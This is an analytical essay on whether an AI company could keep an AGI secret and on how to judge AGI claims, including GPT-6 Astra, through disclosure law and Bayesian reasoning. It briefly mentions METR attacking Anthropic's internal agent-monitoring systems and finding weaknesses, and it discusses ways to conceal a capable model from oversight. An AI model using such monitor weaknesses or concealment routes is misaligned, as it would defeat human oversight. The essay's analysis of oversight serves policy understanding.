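That puts the chance of a leak at about 26% for 50 people and over 99% for 1,000. Reporters learned in 2018 of Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, Dragonfly, and of Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project could stay secret more easily because the AI would do much of the work itself, so fewer people would have to know.

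He may be right about a company that uses its AGI only for research. But a company that replaced its staff with an AGI would have thousands of former employees who knew why they had lost their jobs. If it also opened hospitals and banks, it would have to deal with suppliers and inspectors too. So the uses that make an AGI look too valuable to sell are mostly the hardest to hide.

A leak doesn't prove much unless it includes measurements. More than two dozen people talked to Axios, but outsiders still couldn't tell how capable the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were. A company can dismiss such an account as a disgruntled employee's exaggeration, or say the model was an experiment it never meant to release.

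### Chips, power and sudden results

A large data centre is easy to see because it needs building permits, land and a great deal of electricity. Competitors and analysts can therefore estimate how much compute a company has, but they can't see what the company does with it. Any company that trains and sells large models needs the same chips as one secretly using AGI would, so a big order may only show that the buyer expects more customers.

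A company with plenty of compute and few customers would look more suspicious. But serving customers took only a minority of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, and training could explain much of the rest. Normal chip purchases don't rule out a secret AGI either, because the company could run it on chips it already has.

Sudden results could be more revealing, especially if they came from several unrelated fields at once. A single mathematical proof might come from an AI that is good at little besides mathematics, but a new drug, a better chip and a profitable trading fund from one company in the same year would be harder to explain without a very general AI. To avoid suspicion, the company could credit talented staff, spread the products across companies with no visible link to it, or hold some of them back.

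Research is easier to hide because the company doesn't have to publish it. The first sign to outsiders might be an unusually good next public model, which the company could attribute to more compute or better training data.

### Evaluators and investors

Outside evaluators could provide much better evidence, if the company gives them access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had also given METR internal documents and answered its questions for a report on sabotage risks.

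An outside evaluator with extensive access to a company's systems might well notice an AI far stronger than the public ones. But the company chooses what evaluators see, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from talking about it. If evaluators could inspect any system they liked and publicly stated that they found no such model, that would be strong evidence that the company didn't have one. Refusing such an inspection would only weakly suggest that it did, because every company has trade secrets to protect.

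Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave outsiders another source of information, but American law doesn't require a listed company to reveal everything that would move its share price. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main rule against securities fraud, but can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

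A company could therefore keep quiet about an AGI more safely than it could deny having one. Its regular reports must still discuss known trends likely to affect its results, and it can be liable if a prospectus omits a required fact. Executives who traded shares while hiding an AGI would risk insider-trading charges. A careful company could describe the AGI as a large improvement in its models, which would be true and probably not alarm anyone.

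If an AGI earned tens of billions of dollars inside a listed company, the income would appear in the quarterly results, and investors would ask where it came from. But an AGI that only did research might appear in the accounts for a year or more only as a cost that looked like any other research spending.

### What the law makes a company report

Regulators learn a lot about a product from its users, independent researchers, the press and competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use produces no such signals. That is slightly too strong, since employees talk and spending leaves records, but outsiders can't test a model without access to it. Without reporting rules, a regulator would depend largely on what the company chose to disclose.

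Three laws matter most, and in December 2026 only two were in force.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Covers a model used only in-house | Open question | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Regular report on internal use | Depends on how the open question is settled | Risk summary, normally every three months | Risk summary, normally within 30 days of each quarter's end |
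| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Separate rules on serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

The two state laws are very similar. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control.

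The company therefore has to report only how dangerous its AGI is, so if the AGI could do the work of any accountant or lawyer but the company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, the summary wouldn't have to mention those skills. The public wouldn't see the summary anyway. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of their internal models, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

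The duty to send summaries applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The big AI companies easily qualify. But a lab that strictly followed the popular argument and sold nothing until it had an AGI might have too little revenue for the rule to apply.

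Kwon and Casper found other gaps. Both state laws refer to models used "extensively" inside a company, but neither defines the word. A company can also keep changing an internal model between reports, and decides for itself which changes matter enough to disclose. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check that a summary is accurate.

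Both laws allow penalties for some false or misleading statements, but the sums are small for a large AI company. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a scandal would probably worry it more than the fine.

New York's main contribution is a register of large developers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November and companies must sign up by 1 January. The state will learn from the register who the developers are but, as Kwon and Casper point out, not which models they run internally. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time and also requires independent compliance audits, according to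 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law, but not an engineer who tells a newspaper that the company has a safe AGI. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act. The state's attorney general has still encouraged AI workers to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

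### The open question in Europe

The EU AI Act might require more, depending on how courts and regulators read it. It applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, including for their own use. For a general-purpose model on its own, the Act mentions only placing it on the market. But one of the Act's recitals (introductory notes that help courts interpret a law) treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company would normally have to do this to get useful work out of an AGI, because the AGI would need access to the company's files, code and computers.

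Pistillo thinks this is the more persuasive reading, but calls it an open question as of May 2026. The same recital makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an AGI only to invest its own money might rely on that exception, but a company that used one to build the next model it meant to sell would find that harder.

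Another exception covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it using the EU's rules on chemicals, which separate small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at improving a product. On that reading, an AGI that automated a company's commercial AI research wouldn't qualify. Kwon and Casper also think the research exception is narrow.

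A company outside Europe might avoid the Act more easily by keeping the AGI away from its European offices, though Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if staff in Europe used what the AGI produced. This matters because the EU's code of practice requires detailed model reports only for models on the market. If a model isn't on the market, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures.

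### Rules that would make hiding harder

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose how their internal models differ from the public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of internal inference they use. Companies would also report these models' scores on tests of programming and AI research after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A large difference from the public models would be the clearest sign of a hidden AGI. The test scores may help less, since the best models are already near the maximum on some of these tests.

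Under the proposal, companies could give the most sensitive details only to regulators or auditors, so the public might still not know about a withheld AGI. The proposal also covers only models that work on the company's AI development or core infrastructure, so it would not cover an AGI that only traded shares or designed drugs.

Kokotajlo would go much further. He wants companies to publish their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. No company could keep an AGI secret under these rules. It would also hardly be withholding the model, since 10,000 researchers is about fifty times the number of organisations that had access to Mythos Preview.

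## What a release says about a claim to have AGI

Outsiders may never hear of an AGI that a company keeps secret, but they can see which AIs are on sale. The sale of an AI is evidence that it isn't an AGI, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a company with an AGI would be to sell it. The popular argument wrongly treats a sale as proof.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a sale should change the probability that a company's claim to have AGI is true. It starts with how likely the claim seemed before the sale, then compares how likely a sale would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The further apart those two figures are, the more the probability should change, and if they are equal, it should stay the same.

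In an invented example, companies make 1,000 claims to have built AGI and 100 are true, so any one claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. Of the 900 models that fall short, companies sell 95%, or 855.

| How often companies would sell a true AGI | True AGIs on sale | Other models on sale | Chance that a model on sale is an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 855 | 0% |
| 5% of the time | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
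| 40% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The top row shows the popular argument in its strict form. Someone who thinks companies would sell an AGI only 5% of the time can be nearly as confident in the argument's conclusion, because a sale lowers the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 0.6%. If they think companies would sell 80% of the time, a sale makes hardly any difference. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely companies are to withhold an AGI.

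A 5% chance of selling an AGI looks much too low for the companies of 2026, which have rivals a few months behind and hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to pay for. It would be more reasonable for a company with a lead of several years and good in-house work for every copy it could run. Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers, and ten of the twenty who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep an AI for internal use if it could speed up research. If that split is a rough guide and companies would sell an AGI half the time, a sale lowers the probability that a company has AGI from 10% to 5.5%.

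How likely the claim is after a sale also depends on how likely it seemed before. A person who initially gave the claim a 50% chance, and who expects companies to sell an AGI 40% of the time, should still give it about a 30% chance after a sale.

The age of the model also affects how strongly a release counts against a claim to have AGI. A company might use a new AGI in-house for six months and start selling it when a rival catches up. In that case, a sale within a week of building the model would be strong evidence against the claim, but a sale two years later would be very weak evidence.

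### What a sale leaves out

A sale is evidence about the model being sold, but the company may have a better one. Suppose 90% of companies with an AGI sell some kind of AI, often an older model, and 95% of companies without one do. If a company has a 10% chance of having an AGI, learning that it sells AI lowers that chance only to about 9.5%.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 in November 2022, it already had GPT-4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that staff who had used GPT-4 saw only flaws in the older model, and that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test the chatbot. A customer who judged OpenAI by its product that winter would have underestimated its best model by a generation.

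In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it was selling. OpenAI used Astra to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

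A company can also sell an AGI and keep the best uses for itself. It might block customers from using it for AI research, or run more copies on its own projects than any customer could afford. Suppose that 20% of companies with an AGI would withhold it completely, 50% would sell it but keep its best uses, and 30% would let customers do everything with it. Customers would then see the AGI on sale in 80% of cases, so a sale would lower the chance that the company has an AGI from 10% to 8.6%. A sceptic who counted only the last group would get 3.4%, which is too low.

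An AI's price can be more informative than the fact that it is for sale. A company with the only AGI could charge close to what skilled staff earn, so a low price would count against its claim. But competition lowers prices whatever the AI can do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, compared with $4 and $20 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Anthropic was selling a comparable model for about the same price, so Astra's price mostly reflects what OpenAI's rivals were charging.

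### The argument from modest products

A related argument is based on what else a company sells. In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a company which still expected its technology to run much of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads against deep fake videos". National Review's *Is AI Less Than What We Thought?* said he suspected that Sora was an "inadvertent confession" that AI wasn't producing the promised breakthroughs. Forum posters raised the same doubt about Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

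Newport objected to modest products, not to selling products in general. Reece (2025), who quoted the passage on his blog, called Sora a gimmick but wanted OpenAI to build more tools like ChatGPT Pulse, which he thought "truly new and useful".

The argument is about what OpenAI's managers believed, and they knew far more about its research than outsiders did. It relies on how they used their money and staff, which is harder to fake than a speech about the future. But there are several good replies to it.

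One reason a company expecting AGI in three years might still sell products is that it has to pay its bills until then. This explains advertising particularly well, because ChatGPT has about a billion users, according to Brockman, and advertisements earn some money from the ones who don't pay.

Also, most of the people who build a video app would not otherwise be inventing better training methods. If a lab can't find more good researchers, hiring app developers doesn't slow its research.

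The products may also help with the research. A model that makes convincing video has to learn something about how objects move, and an AI that does office work has to use a browser. When Ben Thompson asked Altman what united OpenAI's many announcements that autumn, Altman said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). One would expect him to say this whether or not it was true, but the reasoning about browsers is sound.

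None of these replies fully explains why OpenAI spent so much compute on Sora's videos when the same chips could have run experiments. The rule for dividing compute implies that in 2025 OpenAI thought the last chips it gave to Sora were worth about as much there as in research. That suggests it didn't expect a little more research to bring an enormous reward very soon, which is the strongest part of Newport's argument.

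Then OpenAI closed Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work, and that the app would end on 26 April 2026 and the API on 24 September. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI had settled how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". In September he told Stratechery that OpenAI was too short of compute to prioritise an entertainment product.

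Some sceptics took the closure as another sign of failure. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Why Is OpenAI Dropping Video?*, disagreed and saw a company concentrating on what mattered. Newport's argument should have led sceptics to the same conclusion, because if running a video app is evidence that a lab doesn't expect AGI soon, not running one is evidence that it does. Suppose, as a second invented example, that a lab which expects AGI soon has a 30% chance of running a video app, and any other lab has a 60% chance. If we start with a 10% chance that a lab expects AGI soon, finding that it runs an app lowers that chance to about 5%, and finding that it doesn't raises the chance to about 16%.

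Sora may well have closed because it lost money, in which case its closure is not evidence about whether OpenAI has AGI. But then OpenAI probably opened Sora because it hoped to make money, so the opening is little evidence either way.

### A claim to be withholding an AGI

If selling an AI counts against a company's claim to have AGI, refusing to sell might seem to support the claim. A company could say that it has an AGI and is keeping it in-house, as people who make the popular argument would expect.

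Suppose that 60% of companies with an AGI withhold it and say so, and that 30% of companies without one falsely claim to be withholding one. In the first example, where 100 companies have an AGI and 900 don't, 60 companies with an AGI and 270 without one would make this claim. It would be true in 60 of 330 cases, so the claim raises the chance that a company has an AGI only from 10% to 18%. Even if every company with an AGI withheld it and said so, the chance would rise to just 27%. With the original 60%, the chance would reach 50% only if no more than about 7% of companies without an AGI made the claim.

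They are unlikely to be that rare while they cost so little to make. Nobody outside can test a model that the company keeps in-house, and no customer can ask for a refund. The claim could also be worth a great deal to a company looking for investors or trying to hire researchers who want to work on the best model. Critics already suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Mythos Preview certainly got Anthropic attention. (Both companies said their models were dangerous. Neither presented its decision as proof of AGI.)

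A company's claim to have AGI is more convincing when it comes with something that would be much harder to produce without AGI. One example is a proof that a computer can check, because the checker would reject a faulty proof and outsiders can run it themselves. But a proof shows only that an AI is good at mathematics, so a series of checkable results in unrelated fields would be better evidence.

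Outside tests are much less convincing if the company picks the testers, supplies the tasks and decides afterwards whether to publish the results. A company that chooses the questions can more easily pass without having the abilities it claims.

Giving up revenue is a less reliable sign of AGI than it looks, because a company that is bluffing has no such model to sell and so gives up nothing. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by a fifth, holding it back would cost about $750 million a month in profit. Outsiders need some evidence that the lost sales were real, such as trial customers who offered to pay a high price. Taking chips away from existing customers to use in-house would also be expensive, and it would hurt a bluffing company more because it would have no AGI to run on them.

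### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the claim came from OpenAI, which was selling the model. It released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with subscribers to follow. At the press briefing, Brockman said of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

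He was vaguer elsewhere. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". In the spring he had said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

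Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was less cautious. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, and three days after the launch Huang announced on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times he had declared AGI. In March he had defined it as an AI that could create a billion-dollar company. R&D World reports that the company could be a short-lived popular app, and that Huang gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. His definition leaves out many things that a competent professional can do.

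Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here or at least close. It also quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who agreed that AGI was a marketing term but thought it mattered to OpenAI because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the Spanish computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras also called the statements a marketing strategy to attract investors.

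OpenAI and Nvidia may have had a motive to exaggerate. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia earns more when AI companies buy more chips. Such a motive makes a claim weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Altman's remark also fits badly with a planned campaign, because a company that wanted investors to pay for AGI would be unlikely to have its chief executive dismiss the term just before the launch.

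Using the invented figures, in which companies sell a true AGI 40% of the time, the fact that Astra was on sale would cut a small initial chance that it was AGI by a little more than half. Under the popular argument, the sale alone would prove that Astra was not AGI. The tests were more informative than the sale.

#### What ARC Prize found

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn the aim and how each game works. ARC Prize calibrated the test on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

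Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's moves to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

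Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in one generation.

Live Science reports another oddity: a draft given to journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, but the published version listed 99.9%. OpenAI may have switched to the better of two scores, since ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower. The choice hardly affected the result, as the lowest of Astra's six scores with that harness was 96.7%.

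Brockman announced that the test was "now saturated". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra couldn't solve all of them that way.

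ARC Prize's preference for the Standard harness makes sense for comparing companies, but the other harness may be a fairer test of whether Astra can do a job. A person at work remembers what they were thinking a minute earlier, and customers normally use a model with whatever memory its developer provides. But even the higher score shows only that Astra learns unfamiliar games very well, which is a small part of what an accountant or an engineer does.

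#### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He objected to Brockman's claim in more detail in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Writing on launch day, he accepted that Astra was impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he said nobody knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had given an early look to enthusiasts but not to sceptics.

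At the end of 2024 Marcus had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about ten tasks, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. AGI Society explains that the two men regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence of general intelligence. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks would take something closer to superintelligence, and that critics keep raising the standard for AGI. The first objection is fair for the screenplay, since nearly all competent professional writers would fail that test too. The video game is a more reasonable demand. Forrester also concludes that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". That is harder to accept if AGI means doing nearly all of a competent professional's mental work, because a system that is barely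 competent in general will probably be incompetent at much of that work.

Walsh was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but such failures matter only if they come up at work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a deeper objection, that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test a model against. That is true of the public argument, in which Brockman, Huang and Marcus were using three different standards, but anyone can still choose one definition and test for that.

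On the competent-professional definition, the results published around the launch counted against the claim. OpenAI itself reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an AI can complete business tasks that involve several programs. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Astra significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Some failures could be due to badly worded questions or awkward software, and no one would expect skilled people to score 100%. But skilled people would have to do very badly for 41.4% to count as nearly all of the work.

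### Better evidence than a sale

Customers who can rent an AI can test its abilities by giving it work, so they don't need to guess them from the fact that it is for rent. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about a claim to have AGI in the competent-professional sense.

| Rank | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders give the AI unseen work from many professions, and judges compare it with professionals' work without knowing which is which | Slow and expensive |
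| 2 | Employers use it for months in whole jobs, and record how often a person has to step in | Employers differ, and the failures may stay private |
| 3 | Independent tests on unfamiliar problems, such as ARC-AGI-3 | Cover a narrow range of skills |
| 4 | Checkable results, such as proofs | The company shows only the successes |
| 5 | The company's own test scores | The company chooses the tests and settings |
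| 6 | What the company and investors do, including hiring, prices and release | Many other explanations |
| 7 | What executives say | Cheap, and often good for business |

A good trial of the first kind would be much stronger evidence than a sale. Suppose that a true AGI would pass 90% of the time and any other AI 5% of the time. In the first invented example, the model had a 4.5% chance of being an AGI after a sale. A pass would raise that to 46%, and a failure would lower it to 0.5%.

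How much help the AI needs matters as much as whether it finishes the task. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A test that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a success, but an employer would soon look to replace a human assistant who needed that much supervision.

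The company's own scores rank low partly because outsiders often can't see how it got them. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that companies can often game such tests, and that people who declare AGI confuse high scores with flexibility in the real world. Live Science reported that after Astra's launch, OpenAI changed the reported rate at which it made things up from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. The two Stanford researchers who noticed the revisions suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score.

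Investors' behaviour is a more unusual kind of evidence. Halperin argues that share prices are hard to interpret, but that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth people expect from AI. By that estimate, real rates would be near 10% if investors believed forecasts of 10% growth. Roytburg reports that Astra hardly moved real rates. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by over 0.1 percentage points on average when labs launched important models.

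Interest rates are a hard signal to fake, because moving the government bond market takes an enormous amount of money. But they reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and investors know only what is public. An AGI that was expensive to run or slow to spread might not move rates for years. Unchanged rates are therefore better evidence against explosive economic growth than against AGI.

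A company that withheld an AGI could allow a trial of the best kind without giving anyone access. An outside group could send it 500 assignments from many professions, each a day's work for a specialist, and ask for all of them back within an hour. The company wouldn't have time to have people do the work in secret, and 500 answers would give a rival little to train on. Assuming the same chances of passing as before, a success would raise the probability that the company has an AGI from 18%, based on its claim alone, to 80%.
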